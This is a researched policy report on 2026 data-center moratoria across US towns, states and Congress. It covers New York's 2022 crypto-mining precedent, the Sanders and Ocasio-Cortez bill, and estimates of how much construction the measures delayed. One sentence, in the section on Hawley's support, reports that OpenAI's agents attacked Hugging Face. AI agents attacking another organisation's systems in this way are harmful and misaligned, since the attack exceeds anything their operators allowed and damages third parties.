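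Before the year was up, in February 2023, NE Edge filed plans for a campus three times as large at the Millstone nuclear plant, less than 15 miles away, according to Data Center Dynamics. In Groton, the commission surveyed local businesses and found that the largest existing data center, owned by the drug company Pfizer, covered about 12,000 square feet. It then voted unanimously to limit data centers to 12,500 square feet. The rules took effect on July 14, 2023, and also required renewable power, a fire suppression plan and at least 1,500 feet between data centers (Dunn, 2023, *Groton votes unanimously to approve region's first data center regulations*).

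Groton used its pause as planning lawyers recommend. The town paused for one year, wrote the rules it had promised, and left room for local businesses. The rules still exclude data centers of the size AI companies want, so the AI Now Institute counts them as a ban. But Groton may not have prevented much construction, because NE Edge's co-founder had run a company that won site approval in another Connecticut town in 2019 and never broke ground.

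### How many places have acted

Few places followed Groton at first. *Connecticut Moratoria* (2026), a dataset, lists only one other moratorium in the state by April 2026, a draft in the town of Morris. Nationally, Garofalo and Adelson counted about 100 city and county moratoria in June, mostly in the Midwest and Southeast. Brookings put the number at 100 or more in late July. By August 5, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. Tom's Hardware put the number at more than 300 in an October headline, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

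The number of moratoria probably didn't triple in under three months. Strisker's newsletter recorded eight new ones in one week of September, and at that rate ten to twelve weeks would add only 80 to 100. Some of the difference must come from a faster pace in other weeks or from counts that include different things, such as permanent bans and expired pauses.

The election website Ballotpedia counted 47 local votes on data centers in 2026 up to November 4, of which 46 favored tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

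### Maine and New York

Statewide action has been much rarer. Maine came close to being the first state to act, but its governor rejected the bill, LD 307. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026) reports that it would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. Developers could not have avoided it within the state, because it covered both levels of government. The House passed it by 79 to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13 on April 14, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*.

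Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium bill, LD 307, on April 24. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, a statement from her office, she said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center project at a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base before it closed in 2023. Mills expected the data center to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

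The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, disputed this account, according to *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026). Mills had written that the town of Jay spent two years working on the project, but Sachs said that some of its permits belonged to an earlier plan for the site and that town officials learned about the data center only after she had introduced her bill. On April 29 the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Mills did sign a separate bill, LD 713, that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives, and she created a 15-member council to study them.

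New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would pause state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for one year, require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable, and set labor standards for building them. Governor Kathy Hochul said in May that she wasn't considering a flat moratorium, but on July 14 she issued a narrower one, Executive Order 62, and made it a centerpiece of her re-election campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). In 2022, New York similarly paused permits for crypto mining that ran on fossil fuels.

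Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold any discretionary permit for building or expanding a data center of 50 MW or more. This applies to new applications and to those the department had not declared complete by July 14. The department may require applicants to state in writing whether they are building a data center, to stop developers from leaving that out of their paperwork.

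The hold ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, submits its final environmental impact statement and findings, which are due within 12 months. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, therefore treat one year as a target. The legislature's version would last a fixed year, whether or not the study was ready. Local approvals continue as normal under the order, and its text doesn't stop companies from renewing permits for projects already under construction. A developer could get zoning approval during the hold and be ready when the state starts issuing permits again.

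Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it supports Hochul's order over the legislature's bill. The group may simply prefer the milder restriction, but its support suggests that AI companies don't expect the order to hurt them much. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the legislature's bill, and she had done neither by November 25, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

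### Pennsylvania, Oregon and Texas

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania set conditions on data centers instead of pausing construction. His Executive Order 2026-05, signed on August 18, tells the state's environmental agency to review a data center's permit application only if the developer has local approval and has made a legally binding commitment to his requirements on energy, infrastructure, the environment, jobs and community benefits (Pennsylvania governor's office, 2026). The main permitting rules apply to data centers above 25 MW (Power Magazine, *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs*). Developers who refuse the requirements also lose a sales tax exemption on their equipment.

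Spotlight PA (2026) states that the order is not a moratorium, and a company willing to pay for its own power and infrastructure can still build. The order may mainly remove projects that were unlikely to go ahead. According to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026), Shapiro said that only five of more than 100 speculative proposals in the state had the permits needed to operate, and that many lacked financing, electricity or a customer.

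Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, supports a full moratorium but could not impose one herself. On September 8 she ordered state agencies to pause all unapproved requests to lease, buy, cross or otherwise use state land for data centers. The pause runs until July 1, 2027, unless statewide action replaces it sooner, according to the governor's office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that she told a rally this was what Oregon law allowed her to do. She also asked the legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in its 2027 session. The order does not cover projects on private land that need no state property. The National Law Review article also mentions an Oregon pause on certain permits for new and expanded data centers, which may be a separate and wider measure.

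Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze grid connections in August, then in September paused approvals of new permits until developers took part in the state's audit and showed that they could manage their effects on power, water and infrastructure. According to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, critics said the September pause had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and did not cover most of the mid-size projects planned in the state.

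Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, takes office in January 2027. She promised to halt new approvals, end the industry's tax breaks and give local communities a say over whether a data center goes ahead. She can probably impose the halt on her own, since Abbott's pause came from an executive order that she can extend or strengthen. But she would depend on agencies whose leaders Abbott appointed. Members of the state's environmental and utility commissions serve six-year terms, and Hinojosa may not be able to appoint anyone to either until September 2027, though one environmental seat could open as early as January. Sandra Haverlah, president of the Texas Consumer Association, said the agencies had gone along with Abbott's audit partly because he had chosen their leaders.

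Her other promises need the legislature's approval, and although Democrats won the House, Republicans still control the Senate. Some Republicans may agree with her, since opposition to data centers crosses party lines in Texas as elsewhere. Even if new laws passed, they would mostly affect projects that haven't started. Michael Webber, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said that canceling tax breaks the state had already negotiated might be illegal. He expects every project now under development or construction to continue.

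## New York's 2022 moratorium on fossil-fueled crypto mining

Hochul's 2026 order was the second time she had approved a statewide hold on permits for a kind of computing. In November 2022 she signed a two-year moratorium on air permits for fossil-fueled power plants that supply cryptocurrency miners on site. The moratorium has expired, so its results are easier to judge than those of the pauses states are now trying on AI data centers.

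In proof-of-work mining, computers on a network such as Bitcoin compete to solve cryptographic puzzles, and the winner records the latest transactions and earns new coins. Mining uses a lot of electricity because the network makes the puzzles harder as more computing power joins, so each miner has to run more machines to keep its share of the rewards.

### What the law froze

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021) barred the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing new air permits to certain power plants for two years. The ban covered only plants that burned a carbon-based fuel and supplied at least some of their electricity behind the meter to proof-of-work miners, but it had no minimum plant size.

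The department could still renew an existing plant's permit, as long as the renewal did not let the miners there use more electricity. The environmental law group Earthjustice, in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), therefore overstates the law's strictness when it describes it as a pause on "new and renewed" permits. The moratorium also exempted applications already pending when it took effect on November 22, 2022. Miners who bought their electricity from the grid didn't need this kind of permit, so the law did not affect them.

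The law also ordered a generic environmental impact statement, which studies a whole class of projects instead of one site. The department had to find out where the state's proof-of-work miners were, how much electricity each used and what fuel it came from. It also had to assess their effects on emissions, water, health, the economy and the state's climate targets. It had to accept comments on a draft for 120 days, hold hearings in eight regions and publish the final version within a year. But the law did not require the moratorium to last until the study was finished.

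The legislature finished passing the bill on June 3, 2022. The Associated Press' *Landmark bill to limit cryptomining passes NY Legislature* (2022) reported that both sides called it the first of its kind in the country. Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations* reported that industry advocates expected it to drive digital-asset companies to other states. In *New York Cryptocurrency Mining From Moratorium to Task Force*, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a pro-bitcoin think tank, urged a veto and preferred a bill that would set up a task force and keep the environmental study. Hochul signed the moratorium more than five months after it passed, two weeks after winning that year's election.

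### The Greenidge plant

The dispute centered on Greenidge Generation, a former coal plant in Dresden, on Seneca Lake, that now burns natural gas. Atlas Holdings, a Connecticut private equity firm, bought the plant in 2014 and began mining bitcoin there in 2019, according to Mantius (2026), in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers*. Company figures in Inside Climate News' *New York Bitcoin Miners Are Buying Up Power Plants* show the effect on output. In 2018 the plant ran mainly at times of high demand and sent about 204,000 megawatt-hours to the grid. In 2020 it sent the grid about 216,000 and used another 132,000 for mining, so total generation had risen by about 70%. (The article gives these figures in megawatts, but they only make sense as megawatt-hours.)

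Greenidge applied to renew its air permits in March 2021 and told investors it would expand mining to 85 MW by the end of 2022, according to New York Focus' *A New Threat to New York's Clean Energy Goals* (2021). Earthjustice estimated that if the plant ran near full capacity, it would emit about 1.06 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, 65% more than its permit allowed. The department postponed its decision several times, most recently until after the June 2022 Democratic primary for governor. City & State (2022) reported that some environmental advocates thought the delay was political, while the department said it needed time to review more material.

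On June 30, two days after the primary, the department refused to renew the permit. Earthjustice's *New York State Denies Air Pollution Permit* says the refusal was because mining at the plant conflicted with the state's climate goals. The 2019 Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act requires New York to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 40% by 2030 and by 85% by 2050. The refusal came almost five months before Hochul signed the moratorium, which wouldn't have covered Greenidge's application. New York's most serious attempt to shut down a fossil-fueled mine therefore relied on the climate act rather than the moratorium.

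Greenidge appealed, and an administrative law judge in the department ruled against the company in September 2023. The department issued its final denial in May 2024. In November 2024 a state trial court held that the department had authority to enforce the climate act but sent the permit back for further review, according to Earthjustice's *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC's Authority to Enforce Climate Law*. The plant kept running throughout the appeals, as amNewYork's *Wave of Big Tech's AI data centers are coming for New York* (2025) notes, although its permit had expired in 2021.

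The state and Greenidge settled on November 7, 2025. *New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash* (2025) reports that the plant received a five-year permit, which pleased the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and angered the local group Seneca Lake Guardian. According to Greenidge Generation's *Greenidge, New York State Agree on Historic New Air Permit*, the company must cut its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030, a 25% cut from actual emissions. If both percentages refer to the same limit, the plant had been emitting only about three-quarters of what its old permit allowed, so much of the 44% cut removes emissions it was allowed but not producing. Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* calls the settlement a free pass to keep polluting. The litigation ended on February 11, 2026, when the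 court dismissed the remaining appeal, which the parties had withdrawn in December 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

### The late study and the end of the two years

The moratorium expired on November 22, 2024, a year after the study was due, and the department had not published even a draft of the study. In February 2025 Anna Kelles, the law's sponsor in the Assembly, introduced *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2025), which would have extended the moratorium until a year after the study was complete. BillTrack50 (2025) still listed the bill in committee in April 2026.

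The draft came out in May 2025, two and a half years after the law took effect. *Cryptic No More* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, shows how little the state had been able to learn. Mining companies in New York don't have to report their electricity demand. The department found 11 operations with relevant public information but couldn't confirm that they used proof of work. Assuming that they all did and that they all ran at full capacity, it estimated that they emitted 3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Those 11 probably emit less, though there may be other mines the department didn't find. The draft offered policy options ranging from disclosure rules to an outright ban.

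Earthjustice and 27 other organizations urged the department to finish the study as soon as possible, according to Reinvent Albany (2025), a government watchdog. The department does not appear to have published a final version since.

### What happened to mining in New York

No public figures show whether mining in New York as a whole grew, shrank or moved after 2022. The draft study gives a single estimate, with no earlier one for comparison. There is also no published count of power plants that the moratorium stopped, and the number may be zero. *New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use* (2022) reported that miners could in principle revive several dozen mothballed power plants in the state, but that market conditions made this highly unlikely with or without a moratorium. The law had no effect on Greenidge or on Digihost, which mined in North Tonawanda.

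Mining at Greenidge eventually collapsed, mostly for economic reasons. Mantius reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent 171.5% of a bitcoin's value to mine one, compared with 71.4% a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026 it mined 28 bitcoin at its New York and North Dakota sites combined, down from 112 a year before, according to Greenidge Generation (2026). In December it agreed to remove 17,090 machines that it hosted at Dresden for another company by late January 2027, according to Basis Desk's *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026), a machine-written summary of a company filing. The site had a little over 20,000 computers in July, so this would remove most of them. The gas plant still earns money from the grid. The company's revenue from power and capacity rose by 58% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vulcan Infrastructure and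 Power (2026), as Greenidge now calls itself.

None of this shows that the law made miners leave New York. China's nationwide mining ban of 2021 is a much better test of whether miners move when a government bans mining.

### How far the precedent fits AI data centers

The state's power over air permits also applies to AI data centers. Some AI companies generate their own electricity with gas turbines, and a law that replaced "miners" with "data centers" in the 2022 text would cover them. It would not cover data centers that buy their power from the grid, just as the original did not cover grid-connected miners. Hochul's 2026 order can stop grid-powered data centers too, because it applies to a data center's state environmental permits, including those for backup generators, wherever its main power comes from.

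The 2022 law also covered only crypto mining, so if the moratorium had still been in force in 2026, it would not have applied to a gas plant that supplied only AI servers. Greenidge is now trying to switch from mining to serving AI customers. Before it changed its name, the company asked for a total of 260 MW from the grid, of which 60 MW has approval. Its latest filing describes a possible 14 MW AI facility at Dresden, still without binding construction commitments, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026). That is below the 50 MW threshold in Hochul's order and the 20 MW threshold in the legislature's bill, so neither might apply unless the state counts later expansions as part of the same project. When WXXI News asked whether the order covered the conversion, the department would say only that it had received no application (*Upstate NY crypto mine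 seeks to become data center*, 2026).

Lisa Perfetto, an Earthjustice lawyer, told WXXI News that there isn't much difference between running a data center and mining digital currency. That is mostly right for a neighbor worried about noise, emissions or water. An AI-risk advocate would see a big difference, because the servers that replace mining machines might advance AI and mining does not.

The climate act is a weaker basis for restricting AI data centers than it was for restricting Greenidge. States without a similar law would need another argument, and New York loosened its own in May 2026, when Hochul signed legislation delaying the state's greenhouse gas goals, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). A data center is also harder to blame for emissions if it draws from a grid that is getting cleaner. The draft mining study assumed that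 70% of grid electricity would come from renewable sources by 2030, although the state admits that it may miss that target. And a company can meet a climate objection by emitting less. Greenidge kept its plant and its computers by accepting a lower emissions limit, which partly satisfies a climate campaign but would not satisfy anyone who wanted the computers turned off.

AI companies are also much stronger opponents than the miners were, though the miners did fight. City & State describes enthusiastic lobbying by the crypto industry in Albany and reports that the chief executive of Coinmint, another mining company, gave money to Hochul's campaign. But by 2026 Greenidge needed $39.3 million from investors, and Mantius reports that it had no other way to repay a $33.1 million loan. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs $38 billion, about a thousand times what Greenidge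 needed. The miners were in a slump when Hochul signed the law, so the law blocked plants that few people wanted to build. A pause on AI data centers now would block projects with customers and financing, so it would probably have more effect than the 2022 law and meet much more resistance.

A slow study would matter more under the 2026 order, because the hold ends only when the state finishes its review, which covers a much larger industry. If that review took as long as the Department of Environmental Conservation took just to publish a draft of its mining study, the hold would last into 2029 unless a governor lifted it sooner. The legislature's one-year pause could expire before its study is ready, as the 2022 moratorium did.

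Kelles and State Senator Liz Krueger, who co-sponsored the 2022 moratorium, introduced a data-center moratorium in February 2026, as Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026) announced. Their new bill was far broader. DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026) explains that it would have frozen all state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for at least three years, including any further permits that unfinished projects needed. Legislators cut the freeze to one year, which the Assembly speaker, Carl Heastie, called a compromise, according to WXXI News' *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). A coalition that includes bitcoin miners lobbied against it.

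Direct references to the 2022 law seem to have been rare in the 2026 debate, perhaps because supporters wanted to present the new moratorium as the first in the nation. Campaigners have talked more about Greenidge and about mining in general. At a rally for the moratorium bill, one speaker said that people struggling with energy bills should not have to compete with bitcoin mines and AI servers for electricity (Yonkers Times, *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*). Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk in early December.

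## Proposals for a national moratorium

New York's order applies only within the state, so a developer can still build in a neighboring state. A national moratorium would remove that option throughout the United States, where most of the world's new AI hardware goes. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an op-ed against the idea, Lacalle (2026) put the US share of newly acquired AI compute at 78% in the first half of 2026.

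The main proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House bill of the same name, H.R. 9442, on June 24, with the same definition, conditions and export clause as the Senate bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### What counts as an AI data center

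Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site is an AI data center if either of these is true:

- A company uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it has either the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware.

The bill doesn't define "at scale". It counts connected or neighboring sites under one owner or operator as a single site, so a company couldn't get under 20 MW by dividing a campus into small buildings.

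OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, easily meets the definition. OpenAI needs it to develop and run AI models, its 824 MW is about 40 times the power threshold, and a standard rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws more than five times the rack threshold.

Ordinary corporate data centers are harder to classify. Suppose an insurance company has a 5 MW site with air cooling and racks that draw 10 kilowatts. The bill would not cover the site as long as it stored records and ran payroll. If the insurer started using a language model on every claim, a court might decide that it was operating AI models at scale, and the bill would then apply despite the site's size. If the site were 25 MW, a single rack built for 20 kilowatts would bring all of it under the bill, even if the company never ran an AI model there.

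In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, objects that many corporate and cloud data centers have this kind of hardware. She is right, but the hardware test also keeps developers from building a site suited to AI, calling it general cloud capacity and switching to AI later. The test also covers sites far too small for frontier work. By Epoch AI's formula, a 20 MW facility can run roughly 7,000 to 8,000 Blackwell chips, while frontier developers train on hundreds of thousands.

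### What the bill forbids

From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed". Because it would also stop work already under way, the bill is much harsher than most state and local moratoria, which spare projects that already have their permits. Microsoft, for example, would have to stop work on its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Owners of half-finished buildings would probably sue for compensation, and they might have a stronger case than the Lake Tahoe landowners, who had not started building.

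The ban on upgrades may matter as much as the ban on new buildings. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with newer ones probably counts. New AI hardware does about 40% more computing per watt each year, so if operators could keep replacing chips, US computing capacity would continue to grow in existing buildings without more power.

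The bill quotes the 2023 open letter but does not limit training itself, so companies could still use all their existing data centers, including to train larger models. Sanders addressed superintelligence in a separate bill with Representative Greg Casar.

The bill's enforcement provisions look weak. It would let the Secretary of Energy subpoena records, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but it sets no fines. State and local agencies issue most of a data center's permits, so the federal government might have to ask a court to stop a builder who ignored the ban.

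### What would end the pause

The moratorium has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws to ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to check that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or humanity's future.
- Policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers.
- AI companies share the wealth they generate with the American people.
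- Data centers built or upgraded after the pause do not raise consumers' utility bills.
- They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities they affect can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidies.
- They create union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Lacalle calls the moratorium an open-ended ban because Congress would first have to agree on everything from labor policy to the meaning of safe AI. Some of the requirements may be impossible to meet if read literally, because almost any large building does some harm to the environment.

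A later Congress could repeal the moratorium in one sentence without meeting any of the bill's requirements, but repeal would need its own majorities and a president's signature. If Congress couldn't agree, the freeze would continue, whereas today companies can keep building. AI-risk advocates who want a long pause might prefer that arrangement, though it doesn't guarantee them safety rules. Congress could end the freeze without passing a safety law, or it could pass a strong one and still leave the freeze in place because of a dispute over union jobs.

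The safety requirement covers AI products before release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without federal approval.

### The limit on chip exports

To keep companies from sending chips meant for American data centers abroad, the bill orders the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. The ban covers chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale. It also applies to reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. The House sent its version to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), presumably because of this clause.

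The clause partly answers ControlAI's Leahy and Alfour's objection that companies would continue abroad. Foreign developers would also lose access to American chips until their governments acted, which could push other countries toward adopting their own AI rules.

Very few countries would qualify, at least at first. A government could review every AI model before release and its country might still not qualify, because "comparable" laws might also have to cover job displacement, subsidies and union labor. Purser argues that the United States shouldn't use its lead in chips to press American labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners. She adds that long-term export controls encourage countries such as China to make their own chips, and Chinese companies such as Huawei could try to supply the buyers that lost access.

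The export ban depends on each foreign country's laws, so it could continue for many years after the domestic moratorium ends.

### The dispute over the bill's breadth

Purser shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but calls his list of requirements a "progressive policy grab bag". She argues that combining safety, jobs and electricity prices in one bill makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them. A freeze led by progressives could also make AI safety look like a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. She would prefer that Congress pass chip export controls without the other conditions and fund an AI safety institute with the power to evaluate frontier models.

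A commenter on her essay argues for a broad bill, because people who worry about water or jobs may listen to a warning about AI risk if the bill also addresses their concerns. The commenter compares this approach to the movement for more housing, which unites developers, renters, libertarians and some socialists.

The comparison with housing is limited because supporters of more housing all want more homes, whatever their reasons, while supporters of the moratorium agree on the pause but disagree about what should end it. The bill's range of demands probably helps recruit groups, since few opponents of data centers cite AI risk, and a bill about safety alone would offer them little. But it also gives each group a reason to leave once Congress meets that group's demand.

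### Support in Congress during 2026

In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the moratorium "idiocy" and Democratic Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*. The Senate bill had no cosponsors in April, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). The House bill had nine in late June, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

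Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, surprised his colleagues by endorsing a national pause that same month. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported on July 1 that he had persuaded few of them. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not articulated that position. By October, Maxine Waters of California had joined the call for a pause, but a Common Dreams op-ed complained that most Democrats were still dithering.

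On November 11, after the midterms, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to back the idea. He posted a list of things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority, which included a data-center moratorium along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise, according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Hawley also worries about AI and opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a law on electricity rates could meet his stated condition while leaving seven of Sanders's eight requirements unmet.

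Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names other senators as possible allies, but most of them want less than a national moratorium. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoria. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants a statewide one. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley sponsored the GRID Act, which would make data centers supply their own power, but Blumenthal has not publicly called for a total moratorium.

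At a November 17 press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch, a group of House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that the speakers included two newly elected members and Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for House debate on most major bills. McGovern accused the White House of negligence on AI. Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid and dirty air and water.

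### Faster permits, federal land and preemption

Meanwhile, the federal government was making data centers easier to build. President Trump's July 2025 Executive Order 14318 directs agencies to speed up permit reviews for qualifying projects, according to Saxena's *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (2026). The order can do little when a county refuses zoning approval. The Commerce Department has explored writing data-center guidance for states, but each state could choose whether to adopt it.

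Within a month of the midterms, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on November 19, with Schumer, the Democratic leader, voting for it and Hawley against (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House followed by 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). To answer public complaints about electricity bills, the law requires new data centers to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*).

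NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, describes what opponents lose:

- Developers can fill up to two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual federal permit, four times the previous limit.
- States and tribes have less power to attach water-quality conditions to federal permits.
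- Judges can no longer halt a project on public land because an agency skipped its environmental review, as one did with a data center in Nevada.
- Future administrations will find it harder to revoke permits that this one issues.

NRDC's list contains no override of local zoning, so a county can still refuse a data center on private land. But Trump and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, have promoted data centers on federal land partly to get around state and local opposition, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet American Journal News that cites ProPublica's reporting. NRDC says the administration is considering at least 35 such projects. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill to ban such projects on November 11, and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan plans to revive one that House Republicans blocked. Senator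 Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who is due to lead the Senate energy committee, is working on her own bill.

Congress could also preempt state and local limits. An AT&T executive has called for federal permitting rules that supersede conflicting state rules, but a broad override would be unpopular. Some states have overridden local limits on housing, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to do the same for something as disliked as data centers. The White House may also see little need for preemption. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, expects construction to continue because local measures mostly won't affect existing projects, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

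Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute told Reason that a national moratorium would take away the power of states and towns to approve data centers. The AI Now Institute wants to protect their power to reject them. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any federal moratorium law that also regulates the industry include a clause preserving stricter state and local rules. The Sanders bill has no such clause, though it does require that communities be able to reject data centers after the pause.

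### What the new Congress could pass

Both moratorium bills expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats according to American Journal News. A moratorium would need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so it would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

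Trump would then almost certainly veto it. In August he argued that data centers make communities "successful and rich", according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). In November he said he would keep vetoing bills Democrats sent him for the rest of his term, according to the Greek site myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate that is 67 votes if every senator votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join. Democrats might not all support an override, since 15 members of their caucus had just voted for BAAJA. A national moratorium before Trump leaves office in January 2029 therefore seems very unlikely.

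Narrower laws have better prospects. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine proposals on electricity costs, water-use disclosure and farmland with a ban on secrecy agreements between developers and public officials. His separate bill on secrecy agreements already has a Republican sponsor. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects Democrats to push for binding federal rules. Such laws could make data centers more expensive and their deals more public, but companies could keep building.

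Spending bills may give Democrats more leverage, because a president who vetoes one risks a government shutdown. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, and she could try to bar the department from spending money to approve data centers on its land. That could hold up those projects for a year at a time, but it would not affect the much larger number on private land.

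## How much construction the restrictions have stopped

Congress is unlikely to freeze construction before 2029, so any slowdown until then has to come from states, counties and towns. There are more than 300 local moratoria, but a moratorium delays nothing in a place where nobody plans to build. Their effect is better measured by how much planned capacity will open late or not at all.

### Matching moratoria to projects

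SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a forecasting model of the data-center industry, tried to measure the restrictions' effect on construction in September 2026. Its analysts, working with AI research agents, checked each active restriction against the firm's records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware reports that they were tracking more than 400 local measures in 17 states, and that the areas under moratoria held about 21 GW of planned data centers. They expected the restrictions to delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW. Local moratoria accounted for 1.5 GW and Hochul's order in New York for the other 0.8 GW.

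The three projects' combined 2.3 GW is about 11% of the planned capacity inside the restricted areas. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of IT capacity to open across the country in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026. Even if all three projects had been due that year, they would have made up only 6% of it. Contractors were already constructing buildings for 22 GW of this capacity, and most of the other 16 GW had financing and site work under way. The firm's forecast had barely changed in twelve months.

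By SemiAnalysis's test, a moratorium changes the date a data center opens only if all of these are true:

- It applies to the piece of land where the developer wants to build.
- It is in force.
- It overlaps the project's schedule, so that the developer needs an approval while the pause lasts.
- It covers the proposed use, and the developer can't work around it.

A moratorium can't stop a project that already has all its permits, and a short one may end before a later project needs approval. Sometimes a project is already waiting on something else. If a developer has to wait 18 months for a transformer, a six-month pause on its zoning application doesn't delay the project, as long as the developer can finish the paperwork during the wait.

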